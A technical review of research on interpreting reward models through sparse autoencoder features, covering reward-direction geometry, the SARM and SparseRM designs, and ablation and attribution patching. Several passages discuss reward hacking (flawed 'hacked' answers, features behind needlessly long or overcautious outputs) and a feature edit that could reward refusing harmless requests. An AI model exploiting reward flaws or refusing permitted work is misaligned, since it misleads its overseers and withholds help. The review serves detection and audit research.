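For comparison, the cosine between two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. All six concepts are well above that in Skywork. ArmoRM's slopes are less than 1% of Skywork's, but its scores are also on a much smaller scale, so the two models' slopes are not comparable.

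On Skywork the score rose in almost perfectly straight lines, but this is weaker evidence that the model represents the concepts linearly than the strong sign Nadaf takes it to be. By default the library adds the vector at the final layer, followed only by the normalisation and the value head. Adding a small vector there must change the score nearly in proportion to the vector's dot product with w_r, whatever the vector represents. Consistent with this, dividing slope by cosine gives about 2.9 for all six concepts on Skywork, so the slopes are almost a second measurement of the cosines. On ArmoRM the ratio ranges from 0.05 to 0.10, perhaps because the average of the 19 directions only approximates the direction ArmoRM uses for a given prompt.

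The labels are also doubtful. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both have a clearly positive cosine on Skywork, possibly because all six directions share a component, such as general fluency, that w_r scores positively.

Nadaf's behavioural probes support this. Each probe compares the scores of two versions of an answer that differ in one respect. On Skywork, longer versions and more confident versions scored lower, although the cosines for verbosity and confidence are positive. Flattering agreement with a false claim also scored much lower, despite the high cosine for agreement. Nadaf interprets this as the model rewarding justified agreement and penalizing flattery. That may be right, but each probe used only two or three pairs of answers, too few to decide between the explanations.

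### Editing the reward direction

A stricter test of whether the geometry matters is to change w_r and see whether the model's preferences change. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) did this for eight reward models in *HARVE*. They used pairs of a good answer and a "hacked" version, which keeps the good answer's length and structure but introduces a flaw, such as a made-up authority or a missing caveat. For each type of flaw, they took the pairs in which the reward model wrongly preferred the hacked answer and averaged the differences between the two answers' final vectors to get a direction. They then subtracted from w_r α times its component along these directions.

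At α = 1, the directions have no effect on the edited head's score. The researchers chose a larger α for all eight models, between 1.10 and 2.50, which reverses the sign of the alignment so that the head penalizes what it used to reward. On the types of flaw they targeted, accuracy (the share of pairs in which the good answer scored higher) rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points. On other types of flaw, it rose for five models and fell for three, by up to 1.9 points.

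These directions had an average cosine of 0.24 with w_r. The positive sign is expected, because a pair counts as fooled only if the hacked answer scores higher, which guarantees a positive dot product between the difference and w_r. The improvement on new pairs, however, shows that a few directions at the value head account for a substantial share of these mistakes.

Liu and colleagues used averaged activations. The same edit could be made with a feature's direction, though it would have side effects because features overlap. In the worked example, removing the component along d_2 changes w_r to (1, 0.8, −0.6). Feature 2's alignment drops to zero as intended, but feature 1's rises from 1.0 to 1.24 and feature 3's from 0.2 to 0.44. Setting feature 2's activation to zero would leave the other two alignments unchanged.

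### The feature-level experiment

Nadaf says the next priority is to find out whether reward alignments are heavy-tailed, with a handful of features far more aligned with w_r than the rest, and whether a small number of features can account for most of the variation in scores on new responses. If both are true, a person could audit a reward model by reading a short list of features. No short list would be adequate if thousands of features each contribute a little to the score.

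No published study appears to have answered either question for an off-the-shelf reward model. In the nearest attempt, *IR³*, which slightly predates Nadaf's library, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to work out what a chat model's training rewarded. They collect responses from the model before and after RLHF and train a small network, with about 98 million parameters, to score the post-RLHF response highest. In tests where they knew the real reward model, the network's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones.

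They then train a TopK autoencoder on the vector immediately before this network's value head and calculate w_r · d_i for each feature, exactly as in the derivation above. Their autoencoder has an additional term in its loss:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (w_r · h − w_r · ĥ)²

The second term penalizes errors that would change the score. This is useful because the vector's component along the reward direction can be very small. In one of the models that Puri and Prakash examined, the average vector for sound advice made an angle of 77.9° with w_r before fine-tuning, so only about 4% of its squared length lay along the reward direction. An ordinary autoencoder could reconstruct the other 96% perfectly and still get the score wrong.

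To find features behind undeserved rewards, Beigi and colleagues compare each feature's average contribution on known examples of reward hacking with its usual contribution. They flag a feature if it raises the score on those examples and its contribution is more than two standard deviations above normal. This flagged 22 features in a model that had learned to give needlessly long answers and 19 in one that had become overcautious. The flagged features' combined contribution separated hacked from normal responses with an AUROC of 0.88 and 0.86 respectively, compared with 0.68 and 0.71 for the reward model's own score (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

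Contributions calculated from the value head can help detect a problem, at least when 100 to 500 labelled examples of it are available. But the features belong to the small reconstructed network, and a network can match a reward model's scores without using the same concepts. Beigi and colleagues also don't report how the alignments are distributed or how much of the variation in scores the leading features explain.

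The experiment would need a baseline for the alignments. Among 16,384 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best aligned would have a cosine of about 0.06 with w_r by chance, so a long ranked list of features with values of that size would not be evidence of real alignment. Explaining the score gaps within preference pairs would also be better than explaining the scores themselves, because a few features that track the type of prompt could explain much of the variation in scores but none of the preferences.

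## Reward models built to score through sparse features

Nadaf's decomposition of a trained reward model leaves out the reconstruction error and, at a middle layer, what the later layers compute. A reward model avoids both gaps if it is built to compute its score from the features. Two reward models from 2025, SARM and SparseRM, are built this way, and both appeared in the AAAI 2026 proceedings.

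### How SARM computes a score

Zhang and colleagues first train their TopK dictionary on sentence-final tokens at the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model. They then discard every layer above the dictionary, freeze the encoder, and attach a value head that takes the feature activations as its input instead of the hidden state. Finally, they train the head and the layers below the encoder on about 80,000 preference pairs, going through the pairs three times with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The score is

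r = Σ z_i w_i

where z_i is the activation of feature i at the last token of the response (the f_i of earlier formulas) and w_i is the head's weight for that feature.

This sum is exact because SARM computes the score without using the decoder's reconstruction of the hidden state. Anything the encoder fails to pick up from the hidden state can't affect the score.

The largest version of SARM keeps the first 16 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, according to *SARM*, the notes published with the model's weights (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Its dictionary has 65,536 features, of which 192 are active on any given response. The model has 4.3 billion parameters, including the encoder, so Zhang and colleagues call it SARM-4B.

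In an ordinary reward model of this width, the reward direction has 4,096 coordinates, which determine the reward alignment of every feature in the dictionary, so two features with similar directions must have similar alignments. SARM learns 65,536 separate weights, so it can reward one of two similar features and penalize the other.

The loss determines how each weight changes. If P is the probability that the model currently gives to the preferred response, a training step on one pair pushes w_i in proportion to

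(1 − P) (z_i⁺ − z_i⁻)

where z_i⁺ and z_i⁻ are the feature's activations on the preferred and rejected responses. A weight rises when its feature is more active on preferred responses and falls when it is more active on rejected ones. A feature that is equally active on both has no effect on its own weight, and neither does one that is inactive on both.

### Benchmark results and the random encoder

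SARM-4B scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, although a sparse layer in the middle of the model reduces each response to 192 numbers, which could be expected to make it less accurate. Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model from the group that released SARM's training pairs, scored 71.8 with nearly twice as many parameters. Zhang and colleagues also tested a control that replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size.

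| Category | SARM-4B | Skywork-Llama-8B | SARM-4B with a random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 68.5 | 69.7 | 65.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 42.5 | 40.6 | 38.4 |
| Maths | 63.9 | 60.1 | 64.5 |
| Safety | 91.3 | 94.2 | 88.9 |
| Focus | 96.0 | 94.1 | 88.2 |
| Ties | 79.6 | 71.7 | 64.9 |
| Overall | 73.6 | 71.8 | 68.4 |

SARM-4B had the highest overall score of the models that Zhang and colleagues compared, which included a 70-billion-parameter reward model (72.2) and GPT-4.1 acting as a judge (72.3). It ranked 18th on the public leaderboard in December 2025, with a score of 73.79, according to its model card, *SARM*.

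Most of SARM-4B's overall lead over Skywork-Llama-8B comes from the Ties category. Averaged over the other five categories, its lead is only 0.7 points, and it scores lower on factuality and safety.

The two smaller versions, which keep 14 and 21 layers of the 3-billion-parameter model, scored 62.5 and 64.2, lower than every other model in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues call these scores competitive for the models' size, but they did not include an ordinary reward model of the same size, so there is no way to tell whether the sparse layer helped or hurt.

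Zhang and colleagues conclude from the random-encoder control that SARM benefits from the trained dictionary's structured, interpretable features and not just from extra parameters. It is less clear that interpretability explains the 5.2-point difference. The autoencoder is trained to preserve as much of the hidden state as it can in a few active features. A random layer is not, so it probably loses more information, and that alone could explain the lower score.

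The control also shows that a benchmark score is weak evidence of interpretability. The model with the random encoder scored higher than two of the ordinary reward models in the comparison, including ArmoRM, which scored 66.5, even though there is no reason to expect a random layer's outputs to represent recognisable concepts.

A more useful control would be a plain value head attached directly to layer 16 and trained on the same pairs. The difference in performance between that model and SARM-4B would measure how much the sparse layer helps or hurts. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a control.

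### Changing a single weight

Because the head has one weight per feature, a developer can change how much a single feature affects the score without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues tried this with safety. They used the method from *SAFER* to calculate a contrastive score for every feature on the safety pairs of the RM-Bench benchmark, and chose the feature most strongly associated with safe responses. They then multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored the responses in RewardBench 2.

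To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues divided the responses into a target set and its complement. The target set contained the preferred responses to safety prompts. The complement contained the rejected responses to safety prompts and all responses to other prompts. Scores clearly rose in the target set and hardly changed in the complement. They conclude that the features are interpretable and causally controllable.

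Much of this result follows from the architecture. Multiplying w_i by c changes the score of a response by exactly

(c − 1) w_i z_i

The change in score is zero where the feature is inactive and proportional to the feature's activation elsewhere. Any feature in the dictionary would pass the same test on the responses that activate it, even if no one could say what it represents. Even in the version with the random encoder, changing a weight would change only the scores of responses that activated the corresponding output.

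The researchers chose the feature on one benchmark and found that it was active mainly on safe responses in another, which the algebra doesn't guarantee. This is evidence that the feature detects something that safe responses to dangerous prompts have in common. That could be safety, or it could be the stock wording of a refusal. If the feature detects refusal wording, raising its weight would also reward a chat model for refusing harmless requests.

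Dividing the responses into two sets makes the edit's side effects hard to see. The most informative comparison is between preferred and rejected responses to the same safety prompts, because the edit improves the ranking only if it raises scores more for the preferred responses than for the rejected ones. The complement mixes those rejected responses with responses from five other categories, so a change in the rejected responses' scores could go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues show the result as a pair of score distributions and do not report the edited model's accuracy.

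Changing one weight in SARM leaves all the other weights and activations unchanged, which is an advantage over editing the reward direction of an ordinary model. In the worked example above, removing one feature's direction from w_r raised the alignments of the other two. However, several SARM features may respond to the same thing. For example, one sentence about code being reusable and easy to maintain activates both a feature labelled as calculations and programming and another labelled as general advice. A developer who wanted to stop rewarding such sentences would have to find both features.

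People change a reward model to change the chat model trained on it, but Zhang and colleagues did not train a chat model on theirs. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did train one in *From Constitutions to Control*, using a different kind of linear reward. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 written criteria, such as whether a response overstates its certainty. A language model grades each response on the criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of the grades. The experiments used 89 of the criteria, with starting weights fitted to a language model's rankings.

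Gaebler and colleagues then changed some of the weights, picked the highest-scoring of several candidate responses to each prompt, and fine-tuned three language models on those responses. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones made the models' answers more conservative, including on political topics left out of training. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful.

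These experiments show that reweighting a linear reward can change a trained model's behavior predictably, but also that a precise edit to the reward can have mixed effects because behaviors are connected. Their criteria had written definitions before any weights were fitted, whereas SARM's features are described afterwards. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) also start from named concepts. They train a reward model to predict those concepts before it predicts the reward, and reduce the labelling needed by choosing the most informative examples. Both approaches make the terms of the reward easier to understand than SARM's, but neither can include a concept that nobody listed.

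### Changes beneath the frozen encoder

Even when the encoder is frozen, a feature can become active on texts that did not activate it before, because the layers below the encoder continue to train.

The loss encourages such changes. Each training step pushes the activation of feature i on the preferred response in proportion to (1 − P) w_i, and on the rejected response equally in the opposite direction. The lower layers can therefore reduce the loss by making features with positive weights more active on whatever people preferred. Suppose a feature for polite closing remarks has a positive weight. If people also prefer correct arithmetic, the lower layers may learn to activate the same feature on correct arithmetic, and no term in the loss penalizes this.

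Drift would matter even though the labels describe the finished model. Each feature is expected to represent a single concept because the autoencoder learned to rebuild the hidden state from a few features, and reward training drops that objective. A feature that began with one meaning could end with two, and a labeller who looks at a handful of the texts that activate it most might notice only one.

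Language models trained with reinforcement learning provide some evidence about the likely size of the effect. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary per layer on activations from a small language model and from every saved checkpoint of its later training on maths problems. They then held each dictionary fixed and measured each feature's drift, which is its mean activation at the end of the maths training minus its mean activation at the start. Only about ten features changed by a large amount. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output.

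If reward training behaves similarly, a dictionary at the middle layer should be fairly stable. But the two kinds of training have different objectives, and SARM's lower layers may change more because the value head sits directly on the encoder. Mean activation can also miss a change in a feature's meaning. A feature that is active on 5% of texts before training and on a completely different 5% afterwards would show no drift by this measure if its average strength stayed the same.

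It would be easy to test directly whether reward training changed what the features respond to. Zhang and colleagues have released both the finished SARM-4B and a version from before reward training, which has the same encoder and the original Llama layers. Anyone could run both models on the same responses and correlate each feature's activations in one with its activations in the other. A high correlation would mean that the feature still responds to the same texts. Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

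The random-encoder control gives another reason to do it. If the random layer was also fixed during training, then the lower layers and the head extracted a good deal of information about preferences through features that initially had no meaning. Some of that information would survive a random projection, but the lower layers may also have adapted to the random layer, and they could adapt to a trained encoder in the same way.

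### How many features make up a score

An exact sum is useful to a reader only if it is short. SARM-4B's sum has 192 terms per response, so comparing two responses can involve up to 384 different features. Whether a person can understand the result depends on whether a few terms are much larger than the rest.

The published weights suggest no such concentration. Zhang and colleagues list ten features with weights between 0.00035 and 0.00089 in magnitude. A single feature with a weight of 0.0008 would produce a two-point lead only if its activation differed by 2,500 between the two responses. Even if all 192 features on the preferred response had weights of +0.0008 and all 192 on the rejected one had weights of −0.0008, their activations would have to average about 6.5. SARM's leads must therefore be much smaller than two points, or its activations large, or both.

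The similar size of the weights may be an artefact of the training settings. The conference version gives a batch size of 512, so three passes over 80,000 pairs amount to about 470 updates. Adam, the optimiser that Zhang and colleagues used for the dictionary, typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each update, which here is 0.000004. A weight that started at zero and moved in the same direction every time would finish at about 0.0019, or at about half that if the learning rate declined steadily to zero, as it does in many training runs. The largest published weights are just under this lower figure. (An earlier version of the paper gives a batch size of 8, which would have allowed weights up to 60 times larger.)

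If this explanation is right, a feature that strongly predicts people's preferences and one that predicts them weakly but consistently could have almost the same weight. The sign of a weight would still show whether the feature raises or lowers the score, but its size would be a poor measure of the feature's importance. Differences in importance would have to come from the activations, which Zhang and colleagues do not publish alongside the weights.

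Because the terms w_i (z_i⁺ − z_i⁻) add up exactly to the difference in score for a preference pair, an analyst could easily count the important features by sorting the terms by size and seeing how many it takes to reproduce, say, 90% of the difference. It would also be useful to know how much of the difference comes from features with clear labels. GPT-4o could describe only some of the dictionary, since many features were rarely or never active on the texts it received, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the features they extract have unclear meanings.

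Summing fewer features may reduce accuracy only slightly, since the smallest version of SARM was almost as accurate with only 48 active features. Nobody has reported how much further the number could fall before accuracy drops noticeably.

### SparseRM

SARM still requires training several billion parameters. SparseRM, by Liu and colleagues (not the group behind *HARVE*), leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a small network on top of it. It uses public dictionaries, so it doesn't require training an autoencoder either.

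Liu and colleagues start with preference pairs for one task, such as telling true answers from false ones. They run every response through the language model, take one layer's hidden state at the last token, and record which features are active. For each feature, they take the share of preferred responses on which it is active and subtract the share of rejected ones. A feature active on 40% of preferred responses and 10% of rejected ones gets a value of 0.30. They keep the 128 features with the highest values and the 128 with the lowest.

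They then set the feature activations aside. For each of the 256 selected features, they calculate the dot product of the hidden state with the feature's direction, and these 256 numbers become the input to a network with one hidden layer of 512 units. This network, which has about 130,000 parameters, produces the score. Its loss on a pair is

L = max(0, γ − (s⁺ − s⁻))

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The loss is zero once the preferred response leads by at least the margin γ.

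Liu and colleagues trained SparseRM on about 1,000 pairs for each of three tasks: safety (PKU-SafeRLHF), responses to adversarial prompts (Red-Teaming) and truthfulness (TruthfulQA). They compared it with four other kinds of reward model, which they fine-tuned on the same data. With Gemma 2 9B as the language model, SparseRM was the most accurate on TruthfulQA and beat most of the others on the remaining two tasks. They also varied the input to the small network, with the following accuracies in per cent:

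| Input to the network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Dot products with random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Dot products with the selected features' directions (SparseRM) | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| The whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The selected directions did better than random ones by 1.4 to 2.9 points. The random directions still did well, so most of the accuracy comes from the language model's hidden state rather than the dictionary. Using the whole hidden state did as well as SparseRM or slightly better.

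SparseRM's advantage over the whole hidden state appeared when Liu and colleagues used the reward models to improve a chat model. For each prompt, the chat model wrote one answer meant to be good and one meant to be bad. Liu and colleagues discarded the pair if the reward model scored the supposedly bad answer higher, then trained the chat model on the remaining pairs. They repeated this for five rounds and reported the best result. The table gives the chat model's accuracy for Gemma 2 9B. The TruthfulQA column is the share of questions on which the model assigned the highest probability to a correct answer.

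| Reward model used as a filter | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| Standard reward model | 78.7 | 59.3 | 62.5 |
| Network on the whole hidden state | 78.7 | 59.5 | 64.9 |
| SparseRM | 79.9 | 60.4 | 65.2 |

The best competing methods scored 79.3, 61.2 and 64.7 on the three tasks. SparseRM beat them on two tasks and trailed on the third, by less than a point each time. The safety test set has 1,000 examples, so an accuracy near 79% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and differences this small could be due to chance.

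Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage over the whole hidden state to a difference between the training pairs and the chat model's answers. They found that the two kinds of text had much higher cosine similarity in SparseRM's 256 numbers than in the full hidden state. This fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it. If every response has a large component along some of the selected directions, any two responses will look similar in those 256 numbers, whether or not the reward model handles unfamiliar text well.

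One reason SparseRM is harder to interpret than SARM is that it uses the dot product of the hidden state with a feature's direction, which is not the same as the feature's activation. In the earlier example, the directions d_1 and d_2 have a dot product of 0.48. If only feature 2 is active, with an activation of 2, the hidden state's dot product with d_1 is 0.96 even though feature 1 is inactive. A label based on the texts that activate feature 1 would not describe that number.

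The second reason is that the small network is nonlinear, so no feature has a fixed weight. The same increase along one direction can raise the score of one response and lower that of another, depending on the other 255 inputs. Liu and colleagues support their claim of interpretability with labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. Of the ten leading features for TruthfulQA, they consider four directly related to judging whether a statement is correct. One of the four is labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks", but another is for concluding or summarising statements, which has no obvious connection with truth. The labels describe what the features respond to but don't explain how the network uses them.

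The version that uses the feature activations directly would be easier to interpret, particularly with a linear head. It was about two points less accurate than SparseRM on each task, and Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to how few of the selected features are active on any one response.

### New models and existing ones

Both designs explain the new reward model they create. SARM's weights show how SARM scores a response, but not how Skywork-Llama-8B does, even though the two models come from the same family. Their scores differ by almost 8 points on Ties and 3 points on safety, so they must judge many responses differently. SparseRM is even further from an existing reward model because its hidden states come from a language model with no reward training. Its features show which parts of that model's activations predict people's choices.

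Training a sparse model to imitate an existing reward model's scores would only partly solve this, because two models can give similar scores while relying on different concepts. Beigi and colleagues' reconstructed network has the same limitation.

For a developer who is about to train a reward model anyway, SARM requires relatively little computing. Zhang and colleagues needed 40 hours on a consumer graphics card to train the dictionary and another 40 on a data-centre card for the reward training. The developer gets an exact list of what contributes to each score, although many entries may lack a clear meaning. Zhang and colleagues did not train a chat model with SARM, so it is unknown whether one would find ways to raise the score that don't show up on the benchmark. Developers who have already trained a chat model with an ordinary reward model can't use either design to find out what that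 training rewarded.

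## Measuring a feature's effect by removing it

Ablation measures a feature's whole effect on the reward model's score. The researcher sets the feature's activation to zero, runs the rest of the model and records how much the score changes. This works on ordinary reward models, which have no list of feature weights like SARM's. It also captures more than reward alignment, which at a middle layer measures only a feature's direct effect.

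### Ablation

Suppose the dictionary describes the residual stream at layer 12. The researcher runs the reward model up to that layer and encodes the vector h_t at each token t. Wherever feature i is active, the researcher subtracts its part of the vector,

h_t → h_t − f_i(t) d_i

and lets the later layers run on what remains. The effect of the ablation is

Δ_i = r(feature i removed) − r(original)

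A positive Δ_i means that the feature was lowering the score. Subtracting the feature from h_t leaves the reconstruction error in place. If the researcher instead replaced h_t with the dictionary's reconstruction minus that feature, this would remove the error too, and the change in score would combine the effects of removing the feature and removing the error.

For a preference pair, the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores changes by Δ_i on the preferred response minus Δ_i on the rejected one. When Riggs and Brinkmann removed their feature for saying "I don't know", the score of one preferred response rose from 4.79 to 6.02. The rejected response's score stayed the same because the feature was inactive there, so the gap grew by 1.23 points.

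*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls the effect measured by ablation the total effect, because it includes all the resulting changes in later layers. A feature active only in the middle of a response can have a total effect without having a direct effect.

Removing features one at a time takes a lot of computation, because every feature needs its own run of the model on every text. Riggs and Brinkmann had about 32,000 features per layer and 4,000 responses, which comes to about 128 million runs for each of their six layers. They could have skipped the responses on which a feature is inactive, but finding those responses also takes computation.

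### Estimating every effect from gradients

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with one forward and one backward pass per response. The backward pass computes g_t, the gradient of the score with respect to the residual stream at token t. This is the rate at which the score changes as h_t moves in each direction. By the chain rule, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, apply to sparse autoencoders, the rate for a single feature is g_t · d_i. Removing the feature changes its activation by −f_i(t), so

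Δ_i ≈ −Σ_t f_i(t) (g_t · d_i)

With g_t in hand, each further feature costs only one dot product per token.

This formula extends the reading from the value head to earlier layers. If the dictionary describes the exact vector that the head multiplies, g_t equals w_r at the last token and zero at all others, so the estimate is the negative of the feature's contribution. At earlier layers, g_t replaces w_r, but it varies with the text and the token because it accounts for the later layers.

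Attribution patching assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate until the activation reaches zero. Suppose a feature for swearing lowers the score by one point per unit of activation up to 2 units, and activation beyond that has no further effect. On a response where the activation is 4, removing the feature raises the score by 2 points. But the gradient at 4 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

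Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, reduce this error by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual value. With a baseline of zero and N steps, the estimate becomes

Δ_i ≈ −Σ_t f_i(t) · (1/N) Σ_k [∂r/∂f_i(t), with activations scaled by α_k]

where the α_k are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. In the swearing example, four steps at activations of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 have gradients of −1, −1, 0 and 0. Their average is −0.5, and multiplying by −4 gives the correct answer of 2 points.

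Each step requires another forward and backward pass. Marks, Rager and colleagues used ten steps, as did *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of how language models parse sentences.

To cover a whole layer in those few passes, the researcher has to scale all its features down together. Each feature's gradient then comes from states in which the other features are weaker too, so the result is its share of a joint removal and may differ from the effect of removing it alone. Suppose a response earns one point for politeness, either of two features is enough to earn it, and both have an activation of 1:

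r = min(1, f_1 + f_2)

In one case, removing either of two features alone leaves the reward unchanged, but removing both lowers it by one point. Integrated gradients assign −0.5 to each feature, so they are good at finding candidates here but wrong about the effect of removing only one.

### How accurate the estimates are

No published study compares estimated effects with real ablations across many features of a reward model, so the evidence comes from language models. Marks, Rager and colleagues tested a 70-million-parameter model on 30 sentences from a grammar task. The plain estimate was generally accurate for features, but it understated effects in the early layers of the residual stream, where integrated gradients were much more accurate.

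Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2. The correlation between estimated and real effects was above 0.999 in both layers. When they patched the whole residual stream at one position, the median error was 42%. The largest part of the error is

½ δᵀ H δ

where δ is the change to the activation and H is the matrix of the output's second derivatives. This term grows with the square of the edit, so halving the edit roughly halves the effect but quarters the error. A single feature is usually a small part of the stream, which favours the method. But a few large effects can produce a very high correlation even if the estimates for the many small ones are poor.

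*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) comes closest to the reward-model setting because one of its four language models is Llama 3.1 8B, on which Skywork-Reward is built. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model.

Guo and colleagues also tried predicting the effects from the statistical relationship between a feature's activation and the model's output. These predictions had the right sign in only 17% to 35% of cases, partly because the predictor used only the last token. It therefore predicted no effect for features active elsewhere, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong. But a feature strongly associated with the output can also have little effect on it. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing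 the top feature in a statistical ranking barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

The estimates are more likely to miss a feature than these averages suggest. *AtP* (2024) describes two causes. When an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change hardly moves the weight, so the gradient is close to zero even if a larger change would redirect the head. An important component can also have large positive and negative effects that nearly cancel, so a modest error in one of them hides the difference. Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching ranked one GPT-2 attention head 27th, although its real effect was the seventh largest.

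Gradients also do worse at predicting what happens to other features. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, removed single features from small language models and found that in 74% to 89% of cases this changed which features the TopK dictionary one layer later selected. The usual gradient method assumes the selection stays the same, and for one pair of dictionaries its median error was 74% of the true change in activations. Selecting the features again from the predicted values cut the error to 12%. This is a problem for anyone tracing a path from feature to feature through the layers, but it doesn't affect an estimate of the score, which requires no second dictionary.

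### Riggs and Brinkmann's procedure

Riggs and Brinkmann combined attribution patching with real ablations to study a reward model. They started with Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, which has about 160,000 preference pairs. After removing the longest texts, they scored both responses in every remaining pair and kept the 2,000 pairs with the largest gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores.

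Riggs and Brinkmann then estimated every feature's effect at every token, using attribution patching with four steps of integrated gradients. From each layer's roughly 32,000 features, they took the 300 with the largest estimated effects and ablated them one at a time, which required about a hundredth as many ablations as testing every feature. They replaced the estimates with the measured effects, so an overestimate could lead to an unnecessary ablation but not to an error in the results. An underestimate was a bigger problem because it could keep a feature with a large effect out of the top 300, and they didn't ablate features outside that group. *AtP* recommends checking for such misses by patching random groups of the components that were screened out, but Riggs and Brinkmann don't report doing this.

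Some of the leading features had to be discarded, a few because they were active on almost any text and others because they reflected residual stream coordinates with unusually large values. Such features can have a large effect on both responses' scores without explaining why one is higher.

For the remaining features, Riggs and Brinkmann guessed a label from the passages whose scores changed most. They tested the guesses by writing short dialogues, mostly about simple facts such as the capital of France, in which some answers had the suspected property and others didn't. If a guess is correct, adding the property should change the score, and removing the feature should undo that change without affecting the scores of the other answers.

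To test a feature labelled as detecting repeated text, for example, the researchers averaged the effect of removing it over five questions and four paraphrases of each answer. The effect was large for exact repetitions, small for paraphrases and absent for unrelated answers. This is better evidence for the label than the passages that suggested it, because the researchers chose the new texts to include cases where the feature should do nothing.

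Riggs and Brinkmann could not change the score as expected using the features that seemed to respond to film titles and famous names, and Riggs later suspected that these features respond to items in a list. For features that did change the score as expected, removal usually closed only part of the gap in score between answers with the property and answers without it, so either something else in the model was also responding to the property or the answers differed in some other way.

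The hand-written dialogues were all under 100 tokens long, and none had several rounds of conversation. Many of the answers were unlike what a chat model normally produces, so the reward model may have handled them worse than its usual input.

### What the extreme pairs leave out

The 2,000 pairs are little more than 1% of the dataset. Across the whole dataset, the preferred response led by about one point on average, so the selection excludes the close comparisons, in which a feature with a small effect can decide the outcome. The procedure is more likely to find a feature that subtracts two points from a handful of responses than one that adds a tenth of a point to thousands, though the latter may have more influence on the training of a chat model.

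Choosing pairs by the size of the lead also favours pairs in which the reward model agrees strongly with the human label, where a feature's mistakes are less likely to show up. In a comment on *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a reader counted the training pairs in which only one response contains the phrase "I don't know". It was the rejected response in 230 pairs and the preferred one in 165. A feature that always lowers the score for this phrase would push the wrong way in 42% of those pairs. Other features may outweigh it in such cases, or it may be less active there. Running the same procedure on a random sample of pairs, and separately on pairs the model gets wrong, would help test these explanations.

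### Direct contributions and patching in reward-lens

Nadaf compared the direct contributions and causal effects of whole components, not features, in two reward models. Each model has 64 components, an attention block and an MLP in each of its 32 layers. To measure a component's direct contribution, Nadaf multiplied its output at the last token by w_r and took the difference between the two responses. Nadaf calls this attribution, but it involves no gradients and is not attribution patching.

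To measure the causal effect, Nadaf ran the model on the preferred response, replaced one component's output with its output on the rejected response, and recorded the change in score. If the direct contributions indicated causal importance, the two rankings of the components would be similar. The table gives the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones) between the sizes of the two measures:

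| Type of preference | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

A component's direct contribution did not predict the effect of patching it in either model. In Skywork, components with larger direct contributions tended to have smaller patching effects. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP had by far the largest direct contribution, 5.60 points, but patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31 points.

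Each correlation comes from a single preference pair, the first in its category, so the comparison uses only three pairs per model. Nadaf acknowledges this and describes the individual figures as point estimates. A single component can also strongly affect the ordinary correlation. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary correlation is 0.42, but the rank correlation is 0.125.

The large effects in early layers probably reflect the swap more than preferences. The first MLP's output depends mostly on which word is at each position. Because the two responses contain different words, the swap gives each response token information about an unrelated word, while the token's embedding still represents the original one. Replacing all the activations with those of the rejected response would change the score by exactly the gap between the responses, which averaged 6.4 points on Skywork's helpfulness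 pairs. A change of 30 points suggests that the edited activations resembled neither text.

Nadaf attributes the small effects of late MLPs to redundancy, with parallel pathways making up for the missing output. Redundancy can't explain the small effect of the last MLP, because only the normalisation and the value head come after it. If the swap had reached the last token, it should have changed the score by about as much as the 5.60-point contribution.

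A more likely cause is how the library handles responses of different lengths. It swaps activations only at the token positions that both texts have, counting from the start. If the preferred text is longer, its last token keeps its original activations. Swapping the last MLP's output then has no effect, because its output at earlier tokens never reaches the value head. If the preferred text is shorter, its last token receives an output from the middle of the rejected response. Nadaf does not report the lengths of the texts, but comparing responses of equal length would show whether this is the cause.

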